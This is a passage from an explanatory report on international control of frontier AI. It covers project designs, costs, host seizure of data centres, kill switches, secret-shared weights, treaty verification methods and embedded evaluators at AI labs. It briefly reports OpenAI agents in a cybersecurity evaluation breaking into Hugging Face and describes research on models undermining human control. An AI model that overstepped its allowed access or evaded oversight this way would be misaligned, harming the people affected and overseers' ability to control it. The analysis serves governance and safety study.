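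Intelsat for AGI proposes hiring companies to develop the models, which gives up another part of the 1946 argument, that the controller must also be a developer. Under MacAskill's plan, a company's engineers would be the first to learn that a new method worked or that a model had an unexpected ability. The project's officials would own the models but would learn about them much as outside inspectors do, from what the company told them or what they could find out by inspecting it.

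Hiring a company would give the project access to the best engineers, who already work at such companies and might not want to join an international bureaucracy. The project could also employ enough specialists to check the contractor's work, and because it would own the models and other intellectual property, it would have a stronger claim to see everything than an inspector usually has. To enforce that claim, it would need to be able to hire another company, but only a few can train frontier models, and changing contractors would be a major decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. Hiring several contractors to work in parallel would let the project compare their work, but would bring back some of the competition it was meant to end.

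MAGIC keeps development and control together, so its scientists would judge the safety of models they had built themselves. The consultants' plan had the same drawback.

### What a frontier cluster costs

Abecassis and colleagues projected in November 2025 that the hardware for the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They started from a $3 billion cluster and assumed that the cost would grow 1.9-fold a year, as it had since 2019. Developers seem to be ahead of that trend. Take the 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2, and suppose that each one, with its share of the servers and networking, costs $30,000, or half as much if newer chips have made computing cheaper. The hardware then costs

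1.5 million × $15,000 to $30,000 = $22.5 billion to $45 billion,

before anyone pays for the building, the electricity or the staff. The prices are assumptions, but the result falls within Belfield's range of $10 billion to $100 billion for a cluster of a million H100s.

The hardware for one such cluster would cost as much as roughly 45 to 90 years of the IAEA's regular budget, which is about half a billion dollars a year. Petropoulos and colleagues want €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years of their European institution, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is 23 to 26 times the IAEA's budget each year, and the spending would have to continue because AI chips last only about four years.

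An owner therefore needs far more money than an inspectorate like the IAEA, but this comparison overstates the financial disadvantage of ownership, because companies already pay for clusters and an international owner could earn much of the money back. Intelsat's members received a return on their capital, and the European plan includes expected income from licensing models and renting out spare computers.

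The cost also depends on whether the project has competitors. American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the European institution would have to stay near the frontier on a small fraction of its rivals' spending. Its supporters point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the leading models with less money. An exclusive project would have no rivals to keep up with if everyone complied. MAGIC could do useful work just above the compute limit on other developers, where a single training run is cheap, though its experiments and security would cost much more.

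MacAskill's plan is exclusive but would still be very expensive. He wants training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. On current trends, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues expect $6.6 billion in 2028, so forecasts this far ahead are a poor basis for a budget. MacAskill acknowledges that his approach would bring AGI sooner, and would accept that in return for more control over its development. If the lead were smaller than planned, the members would have paid to speed up the technology without gaining the time to make it safe.

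### Committees and speed

The most common objection is that an international project would be slow and badly run. Belfield admits that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body whose legal form Petropoulos and colleagues recommend for their institution, began work only ten months after the European Commission proposed it. But it then struggled to hire specialists, and auditors found that it had just 36 staff in 2023.

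Petropoulos and colleagues would keep politicians out of daily decisions, let the director choose the senior managers, pay competitive salaries and forbid extra layers of management without the board's consent. Belfield and MacAskill rely more on American control to avoid deadlock. These measures might work, but they all concentrate authority. An ally that wants a real say over an American-led project has to accept some of the delay these measures are meant to prevent.

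A single project could also produce fewer new ideas. Belfield concedes that it might impose one approach to training where a market would have tried several, and Hausenloy and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety research. Slower progress is part of the purpose of an exclusive project, and MacAskill thinks the ability to pause even for a few months could be hugely valuable. Slow progress does more damage to a project with competitors, because customers and researchers can go elsewhere.

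### One project instead of several

Merging the leading developers would concentrate a great deal of power. Belfield estimates that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. But he argues that rising costs are already leaving the field to a handful of giant companies, and that Congress, the courts and the allies could watch a joint project. A president would also find it harder to plan a surprise use of AI against another country if allies and companies had to know about the training run.

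MacAskill thinks an international project would carry a greater risk of concentrating power than well-regulated private companies, but a smaller one than a project run by the United States alone. He expects democratic partners to insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. His plan adds technical safeguards to the voting rules in case a member tries to take over, such as switches that would let the founders shut down data centres. Even so, a country with 52 per cent of the votes and most of the likely contractors would have much more influence over the project than the consultants of 1946 meant any country to have over the Atomic Development Authority.

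Bostrom would rely on property law to keep the host government from seizing the company. Wealthy and politically powerful investors in many countries would have a personal interest in preventing a seizure. His model also allows several companies to keep competing, which would limit each company's power but keep the race going. He leaves open whether one company or several would be better.

### A monopoly without China

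Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of espionage. The bridge-power and European plans also leave China out as a founder. Hausenloy and colleagues instead imagine the United States and China championing MAGIC together. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. He would encourage China to join later, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier.

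Excluding China may be sensible for a partnership that only wants to build good models. A project meant to be the sole developer of frontier AI has more to lose from excluding China, which could lawfully train any model it liked if it had not signed the treaty. The members would then have to race the competitor they feared most or fall behind it. Much the same would have happened if governments had set up the Atomic Development Authority without the Soviet Union.

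MacAskill proposes rewarding countries that stay out of the project but stop training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The project would divide 5 per cent of the equity equally among countries in good standing and another 5 per cent by population, so China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive only roughly 0.9 per cent of the total. It could buy more only by joining the project, in which the United States would hold the majority.

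Belfield suggests a way to reassure China without making it a member. A joint project would have to tell its own members when a training run was due, how much compute it would use and what the safety tests had found. It could share some of this with China and perhaps accept inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. This might ease China's fear of a surprise, but the project would still be trying to stay ahead of China, and China would learn from the inspections how far behind it was.

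## What would stop a host country from seizing an international plant or data centre?

Nothing on the site would stop a determined host. The host has an army, while the international body has only managers and perhaps a few guards there. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report accepted this and tried to ensure that a host would gain little from seizing a plant. Its method offered the great powers reasonable protection as long as a seized plant took a year to produce a useful number of bombs. It would work much less well for a trained AI model, which a host could use the same day.

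### The 1946 answer

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". It relied instead on strategic balance, which means spreading the international plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones at home, so it would not gain a decisive lead. The same arrangement would protect the rivals if the Atomic Development Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

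In 1946 the United States had the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants observed that other countries had to either trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. They thought these countries would feel safer once the Authority was running equally dangerous plants inside their borders.

Further precautions would slow down a country that seized a plant. The Authority would choose designs that were hard to convert to weapons work, keep its stocks of bomb material as small as sensible engineering allowed, and denature or dilute what it could. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would alert the other countries, and they could use that time to prepare.

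The choice of host countries for the dangerous plants would therefore depend on security, even though the plants would also generate electricity. A host could choose the site within its borders and distribute the power as it liked. The consultants suggested that countries might bid for the safer reactors, so that those with little coal or water power could offer more.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission wanted the treaty to fix how plants were distributed among countries. As Wu recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, it proposed in 1947 that no location should have enough to give its host military superiority. The international agency would settle the details of each site with the host. Fixing the distribution by treaty would have kept the agency from favouring friendly countries, but it would also have made a plant hard to move if alliances changed.

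### What the balance would have cost

Strategic balance works only if the other countries are ready to seize plants too. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the warning from a seizure would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". After a breakdown, several countries would be racing to make bombs in plants that the Authority had built. None would be far behind the others, but all would be closer to a bomb than if such plants had been banned, because under a ban each country would first have to build a plant.

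Spreading the plants would also spread the skill to run them, because the Authority would gradually build up trained workforces around the world. A government that seized a plant could force the local staff to work for it. The consultants expected the American monopoly of knowledge to end anyway, but some hosts might never have built a plant by themselves. The plan would have given them a plant to seize and people who knew how to run it. Even without a seizure, an employee could take a design back to their home country, as Khan later did.

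A year's warning now looks optimistic for nuclear plants. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) quotes a warning ElBaradei gave as head of the IAEA, that a state with a fully developed fuel cycle could probably produce a weapon "within a matter of months" of abandoning its commitments. He meant a single weapon, made by a state that ran its own plants, whereas the consultants meant a militarily useful arsenal. Still, a host whose citizens had worked in an international enrichment plant for years might be nearly as well prepared as a state that ran its own.

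Governments would also have had to agree on what counted as a balanced distribution of plants. Suppose the Authority had 12 equal plants to divide among the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union. If each country got three, the Western allies would have nine. If the Soviet Union got six and each ally two, each side would have six, but the Soviet Union would have three times as many as any other country. Counting by country would have suited the Americans, who had more supporters. When the UN commission's members voted in December 1946, ten supported the American side and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

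Even with equal numbers of plants, the United States would have been stronger, because it already had bombs and people experienced in making them. It would also have kept its plants for some time while the Authority built others abroad. The consultants assured American readers that a breakdown during this transition would leave the country "in a favorable position", which Soviet readers could take to mean that their own country would be at a disadvantage.

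Countries with no plants would have gained least from the consultants' precautions. The consultants thought these would remove any need for insecurity among "the major powers", but did not say the same of other countries. If a host seized its plant, a small neighbour without one would have nothing to seize in response and would have to hope that a great power would defend it.

### A neutral site, or half the computers in America

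MAGIC, the proposed single laboratory for advanced AI, would rely on a neutral host. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has technical expertise, stable politics and good relations with both the United States and China. A small country would find it hard to keep a seized laboratory if the great powers objected, but it would also struggle to stop one of them from taking the site. Whoever took it would have the world's only advanced AI laboratory, so a single site provides no strategic balance. MAGIC's alternative form, a small network of laboratories, could provide some.

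MacAskill's plan for Forethought puts half of an international AGI project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. He chose this split partly to make the project acceptable to the Americans, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and easier to expand. To keep the United States from taking full control once the project had created AGI, he would add kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries could use. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if technically feasible.

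These safeguards matter more in his plan than the division of the computers. But the draft treaty attached to the plan sets out the division without mentioning the kill switches or the split weights. It would even allow the entire non-American half to be in one country.

### How six of nine countries could unlock a model

MacAskill wants the weights to stay unreadable unless six of the nine founders agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with his notes, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. This threshold secret sharing method divides a secret so that a chosen number of people can recover it together, but any smaller number learn nothing. The simplest approach would be to encrypt the weights with a short key and divide the key among the founders.

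Suppose that the secret is the number 7 and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, so that one share leaves every possible secret equally likely.)

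For six of nine, the organiser replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and the organiser chooses the other five coefficients at random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about s.

Under this rule, the United States would need five of the other eight founders to unlock the weights. Even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on its side, it would be one country short. If it seized the data centres on its soil, the other eight could unlock a copy stored elsewhere and continue the project without it. But any four founders could also stop the project by refusing to unlock the model. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, could do so over an unrelated dispute.

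The protection has a serious limit, because chips can't calculate with weights they can't read. While a cluster is running the model, it must hold readable weights or a key that unlocks them. During training, the chips also change the weights continually for weeks or months. A host that seizes a working cluster may therefore be able to copy the weights without needing anyone's share of the key.

Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which makes copying harder. But the host would hold the machines and have plenty of time to attack them. It might tamper with the model instead of stealing it. Abecassis and colleagues list manipulation of a model's behaviour among the risks of using foreign-controlled computers, though they think better hardware security could eventually make physical access much harder to exploit.

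### Ten clusters, five of them in one country

Kill switches are meant to make a seized data centre useless, but a switch triggered by a remote signal will fail if the host cuts the cable first. A better design would make the chips stop unless the other members regularly renewed permission to run them, so cutting the cable would shut the cluster down. The host might still manage to disable the part that checks for permission.

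Suppose an international project has ten equal clusters, five in one host country and five spread among other members. All ten are running the same model when the host seizes the five on its soil. The table shows what each side could have afterwards.

| What happens to the kill switches | Host's working clusters | Other members' working clusters | Does the host have the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
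| There are none | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| They stop all five seized clusters | 0 | 5 | Only if it copied the weights in time |
| They stop three of the five | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| The host disables its own and uses those on the clusters abroad | 5 | 0 | Yes |

Without kill switches, the host and the other members have equal computing power, which is the aim of strategic balance. But the balance holds only if the other members keep working together. If their five clusters are in five countries that quarrel over what to do, the host has five times as many clusters as any one of them.

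The last row shows a danger of sharing the switches among all the founders. The host is also a founder, so it could disconnect its own clusters from the system and then shut down everyone else's. The members could prevent this by requiring several founders to agree before a switch worked, but that would slow their response to a real seizure.

Letting each founder use the switches alone would also make accidental shutdowns more likely. If each of nine founders had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of triggering one in any year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year.

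MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly would not accept shared kill switches. He suggests a milder alternative, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. A founder could then destroy its chips if another broke the agreement, but it could not destroy the host's.

The table also leaves out chips that don't belong to the project. In October 2025, a dataset cited by Abecassis and colleagues listed clusters with the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. The dataset is far from complete, but the gap is enormous. Suppose the kill switches worked perfectly and the American government then took over the private clusters in the dataset. If the other members had only the 79,000 chips to add to their five project clusters, each of those clusters would need

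(1,079,000 − 79,000) ÷ 5 = 200,000 chips

just to draw level. A balance within the project would therefore not amount to a balance between its members. If the host had copied the weights before its project clusters stopped, it could run the model on its private ones.

### From a year's warning to none

A host that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have had to make the bombs, whereas a finished AI model is ready to use. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the host could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The host might not even need to seize the data centre. A few officials or engineers could secretly copy the model while their government remained a member in good standing, and other countries would not get the warning that the consultants relied on.

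The other members have more time if training is still under way. Suppose ten clusters share a training run that takes 100 days, and the host seizes five of them on day 80. The remaining work would have taken ten clusters 20 days, so it will take the host's five clusters 40 days. The other members can finish at the same time on the other five if they have kept a copy of the unfinished model. In that case strategic balance works much as the consultants intended, though with 40 days' warning instead of a year.

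Seizing a model would not automatically give the host a military advantage. New weapons would still take time to build, even if an AI system designed them. But the host could begin cyberattacks much sooner, and could immediately use the model to improve the next model.

The nearest equivalent to keeping nuclear stocks small would be to keep the most capable model out of routine use. The project could run weaker models at most sites and unlock the strongest one only briefly for work that needed it. The host country would then usually have less to seize. But the members would have paid for a model they could seldom use, and would probably press for exceptions.

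Rival countries would have so little warning after a seizure that they may not want to wait for one. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's adversaries may be more likely to take extreme preventive action against it if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat. They propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Putting data centres abroad, under other governments' control, might help show this. A project with half its computers and most of its votes in the United States would be less reassuring, especially to a country outside the project.

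The other members could still punish a seizure. MacAskill lists withholding chips and chipmaking equipment among the threats that other founders might use to bring the United States into the project. They could carry out the same threat if the United States seized the data centres. The host would suffer as its existing chips wore out, but that would probably happen long after it had begun to use the model.

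### What legal protection would add

The international body could also ask for legal protection. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in February 1946, makes the UN's premises inviolable and its property immune from search, requisition and confiscation. A treaty could give an international data centre the same status.

Legal protection would not stop soldiers from seizing a plant or data centre. International law protected the American embassy in Tehran, but Iranian students occupied it and took hostages in November 1979, and their government then refused to return it. The hostages remained captive until January 1981, even though the International Court of Justice had ordered Iran to release them.

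Inviolability is more useful against a gradual takeover. A host could begin with tax inspections and safety checks, then refuse visas to foreign engineers until its own citizens ran most of the site, and finally station police in the control room. Each step might look too small to justify shutting down the data centre. If no official may enter without the director's consent, the first forced entry is a clear violation, and the other members can respond while they still have some control. The rule also needs to cover visas and electricity, because a host can weaken or stop a data centre without entering it.

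The same protection could keep a host out when it had good reason to enter. If the government suspected that the staff had lost control of a model, it might not be willing to wait for the director's permission. The treaty would have to specify who could authorise entry in an emergency, and prevent the host from declaring an emergency by itself.

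## What could inspectors of private and national AI laboratories verify?

If a company lets inspectors in, they can already count its chips, interview its staff and test its models. They can't yet show a suspicious rival government what a data centre has been computing, though researchers who have studied the problem think a few years of serious work could make this possible. In the second half of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and made agreements to work inside OpenAI. Both companies control what the evaluators may see and can remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish.

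### Four ways to cheat

Suppose a treaty limits how companies may train AI models, and a company declares that it trained one with a certain amount of compute on certain data. The declaration might be false, or it might accurately describe the training of a model that fails a required safety test. The company might also have trained a second model without declaring it, either in the same data centre or in a hidden cluster elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspectors' work along the same lines. They point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so an inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part.

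| What inspectors need to find out | Methods available now | Methods that need research or new equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer do the work it declared? | Company records, interviews, whistleblowers | Re-running samples of the work, recording traffic between chips, signed records from the chips |
| Does the model meet the rules? | Tests that the developer lets outsiders run | Tests that keep both the model and the questions secret |
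| Did a declared cluster also do undeclared work? | Interviews, whistleblowers, rough checks of power use | Precise accounts of chip time, limits on the links between chips |
| Are there hidden clusters? | Chip registers, site visits, satellite images, intelligence | Chips that report their location or stop working without a licence |

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the American research institute RAND, consider only computing jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their methods might not catch anything smaller, which is a serious gap for an agreement with a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft.

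### Re-running a sample of the work

A nuclear inspector can wipe a wall and find uranium dust from work that ended months ago. A finished computation leaves no such trace. Inspectors therefore need a record from the time of the work that the developer can't alter later, and the developer needs to know that the record won't give away its model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, and the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describe similar solutions:

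1. A device called a network tap copies the data passing between servers while they work.
2. The tap gives the inspectors only a hash, a short string calculated from the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but altered data would produce a different hash. The developer keeps the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to load the matching data into computers that both sides have secured.
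4. These computers check the data against the hash, test whether it fits the developer's declaration, for instance by repeating the work, and report only the result.

Sampling makes this affordable. If 1 per cent of a developer's records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many millions of records there are:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

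If only 0.1 per cent are false, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000.

False alarms are harder to manage. According to the working draft, the system would screen millions of pieces of work a day, and a cosmic ray flipping a single bit could cause a mismatch. If one honest record in a million failed the check, inspectors screening a million a day would get about one false alarm a day. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate alarms, because otherwise a cheat could dismiss every discovery as a malfunction.

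A dishonest developer might also invent records of work it never did that still pass the check. Baker and colleagues describe further tests for such forgeries, but count them among the problems researchers still have to solve. For the taps to capture all the traffic between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of a cluster. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but miss some of the traffic.

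The chips could keep the records themselves. Many already have "secure boot", which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip produce a signed statement of which model and data it had used. This would give inspectors the clearest view of all, provided nobody tampered with the chips, but such security features have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Many flaws in a chip can't be repaired after it leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost around $120 billion.

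### Testing a model that stays secret

Once inspectors know which model a developer has trained, they still have to find out whether it meets the rules. The developer will worry that the inspectors might steal the weights, while the inspectors will worry that a developer who sees the test questions could train the model to pass.

Confidential computing can address both fears. The two sides first agree on a test program. The developer then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their questions, both encrypted. A protected part of a chip runs the program without showing either side the other's data, and releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". Some leading AI chips already have this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic.

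A pilot with a willing company is much easier than a test between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used, not a weaker substitute.

The tests themselves may be the larger problem. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Secure hardware can guarantee that nobody interfered with a test, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong things.

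### Chip time that nobody declared

A cluster might do all the work its operator declared and also run undeclared jobs. Inspectors could look for these by comparing the total work the cluster did with the work declared, much as nuclear accountants look for missing plutonium. Power meters and other sensors would help them estimate the total. Undeclared jobs might make the declared ones look unusually slow, or make the chips use more electricity than the declared work needed.

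As with plutonium, a small percentage error can hide a large absolute amount. At half their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the Colossus 2 data centre would perform

1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second,

or about 1.9 × 10²⁷ in 30 days. Suppose the inspectors' accounts are accurate to within 1 per cent, an invented figure. The operator could then hide 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations a month, which is 19 times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement. But it is only about 2 per cent of the 10²⁷ threshold in Forethought's draft treaty, and a cheat would need more than four years of such losses to reach it. Power meters are therefore much better suited to enforcing a high threshold than a strict ban.

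More sensors would reduce the error. Baker and colleagues think keeping it small might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

Inspectors could also make undeclared training difficult instead of trying to measure it. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange huge updates to the model, but a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The operator could still serve customers but couldn't easily combine the groups for a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The method would be less effective if developers learned to train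 models with less communication between chips.

Inspectors can learn of violations from employees without needing new equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend rewards, anonymity and regular meetings with inspectors for people who might report a violation. They note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent with 287 people but only 18 per cent with 20. As AI takes over more of the work, a government may need only 20 staff, whom it could choose for loyalty and watch closely. Whistleblowing is therefore likely to become less useful, although it is one of the few methods ready today.

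### What a gigawatt shows from outside

The size of the largest data centres is hard to conceal. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 had a power capacity of 946 megawatts, about as much as 750,000 American homes use. A site like that needs substations and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Inspectors could also learn about it from contractors and from the electricity supplier's records.

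Smaller clusters are much harder to detect from the same clues. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly as much as the average American home. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would need as much electricity as a small town, while a cluster of 16 would need no more than a row of houses. An operator could also hide a medium-sized cluster inside a factory that already used a lot of power.

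Outside observers also learn little about what the chips are doing. If Colossus 2 could devote all its chips to one job, it would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes, and nobody studying satellite photographs would notice. Detailed power readings from inside the facility might distinguish training from everyday use, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if the operator tried to disguise the training.

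They therefore recommend tracking chips more than searching for buildings. Inspectors would register chips at the factory, visit data centres to count them, and leave cameras to show whether anyone removed a chip. In the longer term, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal go faster. The operator could still extract the secret key that identifies the chip and let another machine reply in its place.

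Registers work best for chips not yet sold. For chips already in circulation, governments would depend partly on national intelligence services, as the IAEA often has. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement between the United States and China, smaller countries could rely on the two to watch each other.

### Months for a device, years for a system

Harack and colleagues assessed whether countries could verify several types of agreement today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

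| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources in a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge about risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Regulating the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

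They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then sell enough of the new chips to matter. A complete system for data centres would also need a neutral data centre to run the tests, and the parties would build and guard it together. Harack and colleagues expect the whole system to take a few years.

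Scher and Thiergart made similar estimates in November 2024. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. Engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on monitor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The monitor would sit beside the chip in a sealed case and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. Most of the other methods would need years of research.

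Scher and Thiergart still thought that countries could verify many agreements even at short notice, which seems more optimistic than the "no" in the table. They differ from Harack and colleagues mainly on access. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the chips and insist on secrecy. Governments that wanted an agreement quickly could therefore have one, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

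These estimates all assume that somebody makes the effort. Two years after Scher and Thiergart wrote, the sealed monitor is still a proposal, and its design has not reached laboratory testing. The working draft sets goals of installing a system in weeks or months with existing equipment, and of keeping the cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 per cent. For Colossus 2, whose hardware may have cost between $22.5 billion and $45 billion, even 1 per cent would be $225 million to $450 million. The upper figure is close to the IAEA's annual regular budget.

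International ownership does better in the first row of the table. Countries can verify a shared project today because their own people help to run it, but they can verify only that nobody is misusing what the members have pooled. If the same work were forbidden outside the project, inspectors would still have to look for undeclared training and hidden clusters. Inspection would also need a little international operation, since two rivals would have to run the neutral data centre together.

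### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious people or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

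METR soon used the arrangement to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people, who worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or three times.

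METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it had to leave out.

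METR had fewer rights under an earlier arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen less that was worth hiding. Evaluators who see more can reach better conclusions, but the public has to take more of those conclusions on trust.

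Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. The objection about authority is the most serious, and the October terms did not resolve it. An embedded evaluator can embarrass a company by reporting that it withheld something, but can't force the company to hand it over.

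### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are more restrictive than those at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week agreement, starting in early December, to review the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

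- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce can examine a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal-only models.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
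- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

Transluce itself describes this as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any.

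The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because some of the greatest dangers may come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning.

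These arrangements mostly help check whether a company's models meet its own safety standards. None of the assessors has tried to find undeclared training runs or hidden clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute, so anyone checking their chip time would also need access to the cloud companies.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the provider's invitation. The EU's AI Act has given it enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets it demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

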